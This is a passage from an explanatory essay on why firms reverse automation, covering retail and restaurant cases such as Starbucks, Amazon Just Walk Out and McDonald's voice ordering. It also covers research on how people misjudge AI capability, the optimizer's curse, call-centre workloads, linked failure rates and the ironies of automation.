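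*Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Starbucks called the withdrawal an operational decision to use one counting method everywhere, and said it tests ideas in its cafés and listens to the staff. But Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington State, said the app was inaccurate at first and "got less accurate over time". His café also had to rearrange its storeroom for the app, which took a long time.

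The counts affected deliveries, so if the app counted too much milk, Addison's café would not receive enough. Starbucks gave Rogelberg a handful of more positive comments from baristas, but one of them thanked the company for ending the automatic counting and said the execution "was proving difficult", which partly supports Addison's account. Neither side gave an error rate, and Addison is one supervisor among thousands, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the app worked badly everywhere or only in some storerooms.

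The first reversal probably didn't prevent the second because Niccol drew a narrow lesson from it. He concluded that equipment could not replace baristas in front of customers and that the answer was more staff with technology "behind" them. An app that counts syrup in the back room fits that conclusion, since it is supposed to give baristas more time with customers. A broader lesson would have been to check that a machine works in ordinary cafés before relying on it, but nothing Niccol said in April 2025 went that far.

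Publicity may also have played a part. Santiago Gallino, a Wharton School professor who studies retail operations, told Rogelberg that many retailers feel pressure to say they use AI and deploy it before it is ready. He praised Starbucks for withdrawing the tool. The company responded faster the second time, in months instead of years. That was easier because an app costs far less to abandon than kitchen equipment.

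### Self-checkout

Self-checkout machines mostly work, but they shift the cashier's job to customers more than they eliminate it. Customers are untrained and unpaid, and some of them want to steal.

In 2016 Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, and his colleague Matt Hopkins reported that retailers using self-scanning had losses of nearly 4% of sales, more than double the industry average. In 2022 Beck surveyed retailers for ECR Retail Loss, an industry research group, and they estimated that self-checkout caused as much as 23% of their unexplained losses. Theft is hard to distinguish from mistakes, because a shopper who fails to scan an item can say the machine didn't register it.

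Self-checkout saves little on each sale, so a small rise in losses can cancel the saving. Suppose a cashier who earns $18 an hour takes three minutes to ring up $50 of groceries. Self-checkout saves 90 cents of labour. If it also raises losses by 2% of sales, the shop loses an extra $1 and still has to pay somebody to watch the machines. If losses rise by only 1% of sales, the shop comes out 40 cents ahead before paying that person. So two retailers can reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same machine.

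Several retailers have cut back on self-checkout. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, announced in 2023 that it would remove the machines from all but two of its shops, mainly because it thought customers preferred to deal with people. In 2024 the American discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from about 12,000 stores, more than half its total, citing losses. Target kept its machines that year, but most of its stores limited them to customers with ten items or fewer. Target said the limit was meant to make checkout quicker, though it also reduces the number of items each customer could fail to scan.

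Self-checkout still spread. It handled 29% of transactions at food retailers in 2020, up from 23% a year earlier, according to FMI, the American food retailers' association. The pandemic probably inflated that increase, because customers wanted to avoid contact with staff. But many shoppers like the machines for small purchases, and a shop can fit several into the space of a couple of staffed tills. Dollar General's decision is good evidence that self-checkout was a mistake in its own stores, where a small staff had other work to do and could not easily watch the machines, but poor evidence about supermarkets with an attendant beside every bank of tills.

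### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon tried to remove checkout with its Just Walk Out system, in which cameras and shelf sensors record what each shopper picks up and Amazon charges them after they leave. In April 2024 Amazon said it would replace the system in its US Amazon Fresh supermarkets with Dash Carts, trolleys that scan items and show a running total. Amazon said customers on a full grocery trip wanted to see what they were spending as they shopped.

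Amazon kept Just Walk Out in its small Amazon Go shops and continued selling it to other businesses, including stadiums and airports. A person buying a drink and a sandwich hardly needs a running total, and the system has fewer items to track.

Amazon and press reports disagree about how much of the work people did. The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales needed human review in 2022, compared with Amazon's goal of 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Some later headlines went further and described these workers as remote cashiers who watched shoppers live. Amazon denied that and said the workers mainly labelled video to train the system. It said they checked only a small minority of purchases, when the system could not determine what a shopper had bought.

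Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as review. Labelling video is development work that should shrink as the system improves. Checking a purchase before charging for it is supervision, the *c* in the break-even formula, and it increases with the number of sales. If people had to check 70% of sales, Amazon had moved much of the cashier's work to another country instead of automating it. "A small minority" is too vague to settle the matter, and The Information's number was two years old when Amazon removed the system, so the review rate may have fallen a lot by then.

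In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go shops, though it continued to offer its Just Walk Out checkout system to other businesses. Amazon said it had not found the right economic model for expanding the shops. That model depends on rent, prices and location as well as technology, so the closures don't show that the checkout system failed.

### Voice ordering at drive-throughs

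McDonald's began testing software that takes spoken drive-through orders before the recent boom in generative AI. In June 2021 its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said the system got about 85% of orders right at ten Chicago restaurants and that staff had to step in on about a fifth. IBM took over the technology later that year. In 2022 analysts at the investment bank BTIG put the system's accuracy in the low 80s and said McDonald's needed at least 95% for a national rollout. In June 2024 McDonald's told franchisees it was ending the IBM trial, and by then more than 100 restaurants had the system.

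Voice-ordering software that is 85% accurate gets 150 of every 1,000 orders wrong, three times as many as software that is 95% accurate. People make mistakes too. SeeLevel HX, which sends mystery shoppers to American drive-throughs, found that only about 85% of orders were accurate in 2021. But mystery shoppers check the bag, so their figure also reflects the kitchen's mistakes, while the software's figure covers only taking the order. If the software gets 85% of orders right and the kitchen then makes 95% of those correctly, only about 81% of customers get what they asked for.

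McDonald's told franchisees that it still expected voice ordering to have a place in its restaurants and would look at other suppliers. The trial did what a pilot should, because McDonald's learned that the system wasn't good enough while almost all of its roughly 13,500 US restaurants were still taking orders the old way.

Taco Bell went further, putting voice AI in more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025. The system had processed two million orders by then, but customers posted videos of its mistakes, and one man ordered 18,000 cups of water, apparently to get past it to an employee. Dane Mathews, the chain's chief digital and technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the system sometimes let him down and sometimes surprised him. He said Taco Bell was reconsidering where to use it, and that a person might do better at a busy restaurant with a long queue.

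Taco Bell reconsidered the system but did not withdraw it. Viral videos of its mistakes don't show how often it made them. Across two million orders, even 1,000 such videos would represent only one order in 2,000. Taco Bell would also learn very little from them about the ordinary errors that customers correct at the window without filming.

Mathews's point about queues raises a more serious economic problem. A restaurant most wants to save labour when it is busy, but that is also when one confused order holds up every car behind it. If the software can work only in quiet periods, the restaurant must still employ enough people for the rush.

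### How services differ from factories

A manufacturer can change its product to suit the machine, as Tesla did when it dropped the fibreglass mats and Boeing did when it replaced some of the 777's rivets. A restaurant can't change its customers' accents or stop them from changing their minds halfway through an order, but shops and restaurants can choose which customers the machine serves. Target did this by basket size and Kroger by location, while Taco Bell considered doing it by how busy a restaurant was. This may be why partial reversals are so common in services.

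People outside the firm also adapt to an automated system in ways that benefit them, unlike the car bodies that a factory robot welds. In May 2026 a large Pizza Hut franchisee sued the chain over an AI system called Dragontail. According to Rogelberg, the franchisee claims that the system let delivery couriers see more of the restaurants' internal information, and that couriers used it to choose orders with bigger tips and to group deliveries, which made pizzas late. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but the mechanism is believable.

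Automation can also drive customers away, and a chain that estimates its losses from recorded mistakes will miss those customers and set *L* too low. A driver who gives up on a talking menu and goes to the restaurant across the road leaves no faulty order behind, whereas the bad rivets Boeing's robots put in stayed in the fuselage until somebody found them. Sales figures do reflect the missing customers, but they also reflect everything else that affects sales. Starbucks reported a 7.1% rise in comparable US sales in April 2026, a year after Niccol promised more baristas. By then it had also added cosier seating and shortened the menu, so that figure doesn't show how much the baristas contributed.

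But reversing automation is often easier in a shop or restaurant than in a factory, because the old way of working is usually still in place. McDonald's could have an employee take drive-through orders again the same day. Even Kroger, which had spent far more, had some 2,700 stores whose workers already knew how to pick orders.

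## Why do firms expect too much of a new system?

A firm usually has to decide whether to automate a job before it has seen the system do much of it. Its managers rely on a demonstration, a cost estimate, the impressions of staff who have tried the system, or a vendor's claims. Any of these can be too favourable, and even careful, unbiased managers sometimes expect too much.

### Generalising from a few successes

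Someone who can answer college physics questions can almost certainly do basic arithmetic. People make similar inferences about AI, but these are less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the inferences people make about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people who have seen a model answer one question judge its chances of answering another correctly.

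To measure this, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked them to predict again. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles, and the survey collected 18,972 examples. Most random pairs of questions left people's predictions unchanged, so the researchers focused on pairs that seemed likely to change them.

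The researchers also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT would pick the one that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the answer people saw was correct. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways.

Consistency doesn't help if the model's abilities follow a different pattern. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, a weak model can do only arithmetic, while a strong one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user gives the weak model 100 arithmetic questions. Because the strong model seems good at mathematics in general, the user gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. The weak model gets everything right, and the strong one gets a third of its questions wrong.

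To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers used BERT's predictions as a stand-in for people's beliefs and compared them with the answers of eight language models. If a person's belief that the model will be right is *b*, the score for one question is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, where α sets how much wrong answers matter. The researchers then rescaled the total so that 1 was a perfect score.

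For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right (α = 1), GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who requires a 99% likelihood because mistakes have very serious consequences (α = 99), GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

That gap is small, and with only 500 sampled pairs of questions it may be partly chance. All the scores are low, which matters more. When α is 99, almost all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means people would have been roughly 60% confident that the model would answer them correctly. GPT-4's greater ability did not make its mistakes easier to foresee. But the models are now old, and BERT only approximates what people believe. Each person also saw just one answer before revising a prediction, whereas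 a firm can see hundreds.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such mistakes because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave a 2023-era version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and did no worse on the problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems, though the effect was half as strong as when they predicted a human's results. They also raised their opinion of ChatGPT more after it solved a problem that was hard for people than after it solved an easy one.

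More experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. But 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box".

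Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make that mistake likely, and only 117 people took part, so 34% is not an estimate of how often firms make it. The same habit can make people reject a good system after one silly mistake. But the habit fits Musk's account of Tesla's robots, which struggled with jobs that people find easy.

Beliefs like these affect what people hand over to an AI. In the experiments reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a participant's belief in the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they delegated a decision to it. Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to another, though unevenly. This is a particular risk with a general-purpose assistant, because a firm that buys it for the tasks it does well can use the same interface for tasks it does badly.

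### Choosing the best-looking project

A firm can expect too much of a new system even if its analysts' estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, because the highest estimate is the one most likely to be too high.

Suppose a firm is considering ten automation projects, all of which are really worth nothing. Its analysts' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. Let Φ(*x*) be the chance that one estimate is below *x* million dollars. The chance that all ten are below *x*, and therefore that the largest is, is Φ(*x*)¹⁰. If φ is the height of the bell curve, the average of the largest estimate is

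10 ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54

So the best-looking project appears to be worth about $1.54 million, although nobody has made a biased estimate.

The same thing happens when the projects differ in value. Call the project the firm picks A and the project with the highest true value B. The firm's estimate for A is at least as high as its estimate for B, or it would have picked B. Its estimate for B is right on average, and B is worth at least as much as A. So the firm's estimate for A is, on average, at least as high as A's true value, and it is higher if errors can ever change which project the firm picks.

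The disappointment is larger when the options are closer in value. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated a choice among three options. When all three were equally good, the winner fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. The shortfall was 0.54 when the options were one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they were three apart. It also grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations with 30 equally good ones, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

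Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the firm would have expected of such a project before studying it. Suppose that the true values of similar projects follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation τ, and that the errors have standard deviation σ. If the analysts' estimate is *V*, the firm should revise it to

*wV* + (1 − *w*)*m*, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

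In the example, every project is worth nothing, so *m*, τ and *w* are all zero, and the revised estimate is correctly zero. More realistically, projects might be worth nothing on average but have a standard deviation of $0.5 million. Then *w* is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The largest of the ten estimates will average about $1.72 million, and the firm should cut it to $0.34 million, which is what the chosen project will be worth on average.

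The correction can also change which project ranks higher. Suppose analysts value a familiar type of conveyor at $0.8 million, with a standard error of $0.25 million, and a new type of robot at $1.5 million, with a standard error of $1 million. With the same prior, *w* is 0.8 for the conveyor and 0.2 for the robot, so their estimates fall to $0.64 million and $0.30 million. A firm that skips the correction will therefore tend to favour new technology simply because estimates of its value are less certain.

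Selection also happens between firms. If ten firms study the same worthless robot and only the most hopeful one buys it, the buyer will have overestimated its value by an average of $1.54 million, even though the ten estimates were right on average. Famous early failures may therefore reflect which firms go first more than how optimistic firms generally are.

The correction is hard to apply because a firm rarely knows *m* or τ for a technology nobody has used. The correction also can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If ten estimates rely on the same vendor's flattering test results, they will all be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error. How much selection contributes to failed automation is also hard to measure, because firms seldom build the projects they reject and so rarely learn whether those estimates were more accurate.

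### Planning from the inside

People planning their own projects tend to add up the steps they imagine, which leaves out the problems they haven't imagined. They therefore underestimate how long the work will take and what it will cost, even when they know that similar projects overran. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. Planners can instead start from a reference class, a set of comparable past projects, and look at how those turned out.

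The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, analysed confidential data from 34 companies on 44 plants in the chemical, oil and minerals industries (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*). Most were pioneer plants, the first of their kind, and companies repeatedly underestimated what these would cost to build. More than half of the 44 plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up, by which time a company might expect to have fixed the early faults.

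RAND had earlier studied ten projects to build new kinds of energy plant. The companies had sharply raised their cost estimates for all ten, even after adjusting for inflation. They had completed only four, and three of those performed poorly.

Merrow and colleagues found that most of the variation in cost-estimate errors depended on how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Inflation, new regulations, changes in scope, bad weather and strikes, which many people had blamed, were not the main causes. New technology also explained much of the variation in output, as did whether the plant handled solid materials. A company could have known all these things about its project long before it began detailed engineering.

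An earlier RAND report, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), listed scope changes among the main causes of estimation errors for new technologies in general. The 1981 study is better evidence about process plants because it tested the explanations statistically, but scope changes may well matter more elsewhere. For example, a firm that keeps adding duties to an AI agent is changing the project after estimating its cost.

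The planning fallacy is only one possible explanation for RAND's results. Companies build the plants whose estimates look good, so the optimizer's curse would also make costs exceed estimates, and the gap would be larger when the technology is new and the estimates are uncertain. Some engineers may also have given low estimates to get their projects approved.

A reference class helps in each case because it supplies the prior needed to correct for the optimizer's curse. Horvath (1983), in *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual*, showed planners how to use RAND's equations to predict the cost growth and performance of a new plant. But a firm still has to choose the right class. A restaurant chain considering voice ordering could look at its past software projects, other chains' voice systems or the vendor's other customers, and might get three different forecasts. Past results also go out of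 date quickly with AI, so results from 2024 could make a firm too pessimistic in late 2026.

### Misreading experience

Users can misjudge how much a system is helping them, so experience with it may not correct a bad forecast. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 experienced software developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

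The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. These times came from the developers' own reports on each task, which contradicted their overall impression. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

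Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Several of the five were specific to developers who knew large, demanding projects very well. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The researchers warned that later AI might well speed up the same developers.

AI's effect on developers' speed has probably improved since METR's original study. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had been in the original study took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk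 doing without it.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, compared with 6% overall. So developers had some idea where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much.

The slowdown has ended, but there may still be a gap between how fast people feel they work with AI and their measured speed. METR knows of no other study that has compared the two for the same people and the same measure, so it is unclear how large the gap is with current tools. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff,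 who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

An accurate measure of how much AI speeds up a task can differ from an accurate measure of the value it adds. A researcher might use AI to build an unimportant dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it without AI. A firm that counts the whole week as a saving will set *s* in the break-even formula too high.

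Some of the answers were probably wrong. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. These were the most extreme answers, so they don't show how much a typical respondent exaggerated. But a deployer that judges a trial by asking the participants may keep a tool that saves nothing. It is more reliable to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and record the time they take, at least while staff are still willing to do some of them without it.

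### Vendors, investors and rivals

The people who promote a system don't always lose money when it disappoints. A vendor's contract may protect it from some of the loss, as Ocado's did when Kroger closed warehouses and had to compensate Ocado. A vendor can also choose which tasks to demonstrate, and if buyers think like the participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, it benefits from choosing tasks that people find hard. Buyers can then overestimate the system even if the vendor never lies.

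A chief executive may also gain from announcing automation before anyone knows whether it works, if investors reward such announcements. Gallino's comment that retailers feel pressure to say they use AI fits this explanation. But the evidence about vendors and investors is mostly anecdotal.

Employees can have a similar conflict of interest. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a worker saves effort by giving a task to AI, while the organisation bears the consequences of mistakes. The worker therefore delegates some tasks that the organisation would rather keep with people, and delegates more of them when the AI's performance is uneven. In another theoretical model, from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers sometimes delegate too much even when they know exactly how often the AI succeeds. Slightly overestimating that rate, as 70% instead of 65%, makes the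 problem worse.

Competition can give a firm a good reason to adopt a system that will probably fail. If the firm would gain $3 million over its rivals by succeeding and lose $1 million by failing, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 25%. A firm that correctly puts the chance at 30% should go ahead, even though seven in ten such attempts will fail. An outsider who sees only the failures might conclude that these firms were overconfident.

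Competition can lead firms to automate too much even when the technology works exactly as they expected. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows this with a model in which displaced workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages, but most of the loss from that worker's reduced spending falls on other firms.

Suppose *N* identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves *s*, as in the break-even formula, but reduces spending on the industry's products by *d*. Each firm bears only *d*/*N* of that loss. Tasks also become harder to automate as the firm goes on, so the cost of integrating the next one rises steadily from zero to *k* as the automated share rises from zero to 100%. Each firm stops when this cost equals its own net gain, so the share it automates is

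(*s* − *d*/*N*) / *k*

If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss and automate only

(*s* − *d*) / *k*

Suppose a worker costs $100 a task and AI costs $30, so *s* is $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so *d* is $35. If there are seven firms and *k* is $100, each firm counts only its own $5 share of the lost spending and automates 65% of its tasks, though their combined profit would be highest at 35%. Averaged over all tasks, automated or not, automation adds about $1.63 of profit per task at 65% and $6.13 at 35%, so the race to automate hurts owners as well as workers.

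In the model, a firm that knows this still does best to automate 65%, whatever its rivals do, because holding back would give up its own savings without stopping the others from cutting their workers' pay. A monopolist would automate 35%, since it would bear the whole loss. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs, *d* would be negative, and competing firms would automate too little.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of their pay displaced workers would have spent in the industry that laid them off. Half is far too high for most industries. Car workers, for example, don't spend half their pay on cars. At 2%, *d* falls to $1.40, and the seven firms automate 69.8% of their tasks when 68.6% would be best. The argument is more plausible for the economy as a whole, where workers do spend most of their pay. Even there, the result is theoretical, and Hemenway Falk and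 Tsoukalas don't measure how much excess automation has occurred.

Still, the model shows that firms can automate too much without misjudging anything. The firms in it correctly predict the technology, their rivals' behaviour and the fall in demand, yet they automate more than is good for them as a group. Each gets what it expected, so none has a reason to give the work back to people. A firm that does go back must have learned something it didn't know when it automated, or its circumstances must have changed.

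## Which kinds of failure force a firm to go back?

A firm can find that an automated system isn't worth keeping even when it does its task well. The system may leave staff with the slowest cases, stop whenever a neighbouring machine stops, create work for other people, sit idle for lack of customers, or hand control in an emergency to people who are out of practice.

### Exceptions

Automation usually takes over the easy cases, because designers can specify and test those. The cases left to staff take longer, so the number of cases they handle falls faster than their workload.

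Suppose a call centre receives 100 calls an hour. Seventy are simple and take 3 minutes, and 30 are exceptions that take 12 minutes each. Staff spend 210 minutes on the simple calls and 360 on the exceptions, or 570 in all. If a chatbot handles every simple call perfectly, staff take 70% fewer calls but have only 37% less work.

A manager who plans from call counts will cut staff by 70%. If the staff were fully occupied before the cut, the remaining 30% can supply only 171 of every 360 minutes of work that callers need, and the queue will grow every hour. ICMI, a trade body for contact centres, says that planning from call counts is the usual method and warns that it burns people out.

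Even a 37% cut would lengthen the wait. For one employee answering calls that arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of

ρ / (1 − ρ) × E[*S*²] / (2E[*S*])

where ρ is the share of time the employee is busy, *S* is the length of a call and E[ ] means the average. If the employee is busy 90% of the time, callers wait 39 minutes on average with the original mix of calls and 54 minutes when every call takes 12. Waits are much shorter in a large team, but longer calls lengthen them there too. Staff may also be unable to stay busy 90% of the time once every call is hard. Pasto (2026), in *When AI Gets Smarter, Agents Get Burnout*, writes that many agents find a constant stream of difficult, emotional calls draining.

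When a chatbot fails to help customers, they often have to explain everything again to the next agent. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, call this a cold transfer. In their survey, customers preferred a warm transfer, in which the first agent passes on the details, even if it meant a longer wait. If starting again adds a minute to each of the 30 remaining calls, the chatbot saves 32% of the work instead of 37%.

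Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had a similar experience, though it moved people to websites and an app more than to AI. According to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024), HMRC's advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, but each took 21% longer, so the hours they spent on calls fell by only 6%. The auditors attribute the longer calls partly to simple queries moving online. They also suggest that taxpayers' affairs had become more complicated, that advisers may have become less efficient, and that callers who finally got through may have asked about several things at once.

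Few firms seem to have cut staff as sharply as call counts would suggest. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner, only 21% had reduced staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. That fits the arithmetic, but slow adoption or growing demand could also explain the limited cuts.

Leaving the hard cases to people can improve service if the firm keeps enough staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. An AI agent handled suitable chats, and workers could step in. Those chats became shorter, but customers rated them substantially lower. The chats that the AI could not take went better than before, apparently because workers gave them more attention,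 and overall quality did not change materially. Dada and colleagues find in a theoretical model that adding a chatbot can improve a firm's service but may not reduce the number of staff it needs. That would disappoint a firm that bought the chatbot to cut its payroll.

Firms could avoid some of these mistakes by considering waiting times when they decide how much to automate. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) considers social media platforms, where an AI model settles clear-cut cases and people review the rest. Platforms usually base the model's share of cases on its accuracy. The paper proposes also considering the cost of hiring reviewers and how long cases wait. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats the choice as one a firm should keep revising as it learns how well its chatbot and staff perform.

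### Linked steps

Suppose an assembly line has 50 stations, each of which works 99.5% of the time. If they break down independently and the whole line stops whenever one does, the line runs only 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, of the time. (It runs 80% of the time if stations can't break down while the line is stopped.) An engineer who tested the stations one by one would find that each works very well. For the line to run 95% of the time, each station would need to work 99.9% of the time, which means cutting its downtime by four-fifths.

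Manufacturers protect a line with buffers, which are stocks of unfinished products between stations. When one station breaks down, the stations after it can keep working from the stock. If large buffers divided the line into five groups of ten stations, each group could run about 95% of the time, and the output of the whole line would approach 95% of its maximum.

Buffers take up space and tie up money, and small ones don't help for long. If a line makes a car every two minutes and a repair takes 20, the buffer must hold ten cars. Buffers also delay the discovery of defects. If a station starts fitting a part badly, nobody at the next station sees it until the first bad car has passed through the buffer, and by then nine more may be waiting behind it.

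A buffer can't help two machines that must act on the same object at the same moment, as Boeing's paired robots did. If each robot is in the right place at the right time for 99.9% of rivets, and their errors are independent, about one joint in 500 will be bad. Over 60,000 rivets, people would have to find and redo about 120 joints.

People make a production line less fragile because they can improvise. A mechanic who finds a hole slightly out of place can fetch a different part or do another job first. Boeing had never measured such adjustments, and a firm that hasn't will underestimate what a robot has to replace. Chief Executive's *Manufacturers Firing Robots, Re-hiring Humans* cites Ron Harbour, a car-industry consultant, who thinks that only people can adjust to changing needs on flexible assembly lines. The magazine adds that a robot that replaces one worker sometimes needs two others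 to program and manage it. If that happens often, the firm needs more labour than before, even when the robots work properly.

The same multiplication applies to AI agents. An agent that gets each step of a task right 99.5% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error 78% of the time. At 98% accuracy per step, that falls to 36%.

But an agent can make an error and still finish the task correctly if it notices the error and tries again. Suppose it makes an error on 2% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors. Uncorrected errors then affect only 0.2% of steps, and it completes the 50-step task correctly 90% of the time. The assembly line is therefore a poor guide to long tasks, and a firm that calculates from the raw error rate will underestimate the agent.

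Recovery has limits, however. An agent may be unable to recover a payment it sent to the wrong person. It may also miss an error for the same reason it made it. If it misread the instructions, it will probably check its work against the same misreading. A broken station stops the line where everyone can see it, but an agent may build 40 more steps on a wrong answer.

### Moved work

Automation often moves work to people whose time the savings estimate leaves out. Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft 1,000 letters a week and saves ten minutes on each, for a total of 167 hours a week. Another department spends 67 hours checking the letters, at four minutes each, and 25 hours rewriting a tenth of them, at 15 minutes each. The letters also lead to 50 extra complaints that take staff half an hour each, for another 25 hours. The department that bought the AI reports saving 167 hours, but the insurer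 saves only 50.

Sometimes the new system creates extra demand for the old one. *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?* examines a large American health insurer that let customers look up their policies and claims online. The insurer had expected the website to replace telephone calls at a far lower cost per contact, but customers who used it made 14% more calls. Calls about information that was clear and easy to find fell by 29%, but calls about ambiguous information rose substantially because the website gave people new things to worry about.

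At HMRC, much of the work moved to callers. The National Audit Office estimates that taxpayers and their representatives spent 7.0 million hours waiting to speak to an adviser in 2022–23, up from 3.2 million three years earlier. Advisers spent about 0.3 million fewer hours on calls, so callers waited roughly 12 extra hours for each hour advisers saved. HMRC also had more taxpayers to serve and had redeployed staff during the pandemic, so the move online did not cause all the extra waiting. But a calculation that counted only HMRC's own hours would have shown an improvement.

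HMRC also ended some calls after a recorded message that directed people to its website. It could not tell whether they then solved their problem online. HMRC estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 came from its own delays and mistakes, customers' errors, or people checking on progress. If a customer turned away by the recording calls again a week later about the same problem, HMRC may count one successful diversion and one avoidable call.

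A firm eventually pays for work that automation shifts to its own staff, even if it takes a while to notice. It may never pay for work shifted to customers, especially if they can't go elsewhere, like taxpayers dealing with a tax authority.

### Under-used capacity

Suppose an automated warehouse has fixed costs of $40 million a year and earns $8 on each order after the costs of picking and delivering it. It needs 5 million orders a year to break even. With 3 million, it earns only $24 million toward its fixed costs and so loses $16 million, even if its machines never fail. If better robots saved another 50 cents an order, it would still lose $14.5 million.

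Breaking even doesn't justify the warehouse if the firm could make more by filling orders by hand. Suppose filling them in shops earns only $3 an order but has fixed costs of just $5 million. With 5 million orders, the shops make $10 million and the warehouse makes nothing. Both make $16 million at 7 million orders, and the warehouse makes more only above that. A firm can reduce wages when orders fall, but automation replaces them with fixed costs, so the firm has more reason to delay automating when demand is less certain.

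If the firm has already built the warehouse, and $25 million of the annual fixed cost is depreciation on equipment it can't resell, closing the site would avoid only the other $15 million. With 3 million orders, keeping the site open brings in $9 million more cash than closing it and losing the orders. The firm should close it only if orders fall below about 1.9 million, or if it could earn more than $9 million by filling the orders another way. Its shops would earn only $4 million from the same orders.

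A firm may therefore be right to keep running an automated site that it should not have built. This is one reason the date when a site closes, as Kroger's warehouses did, is a poor guide to when managers realised their mistake.

### Taking over from the machine

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is about the people left to monitor an automated process and take control when something goes wrong. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but still depend on those operators in an emergency.

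Taking over is hard for someone who hasn't been in control. Manual skills fade without practice, and an operator who has lost them tends to overshoot and then has to correct the overshoot. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this. Someone responding to an alarm may not have that time. Yet people take over mostly when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than usual.

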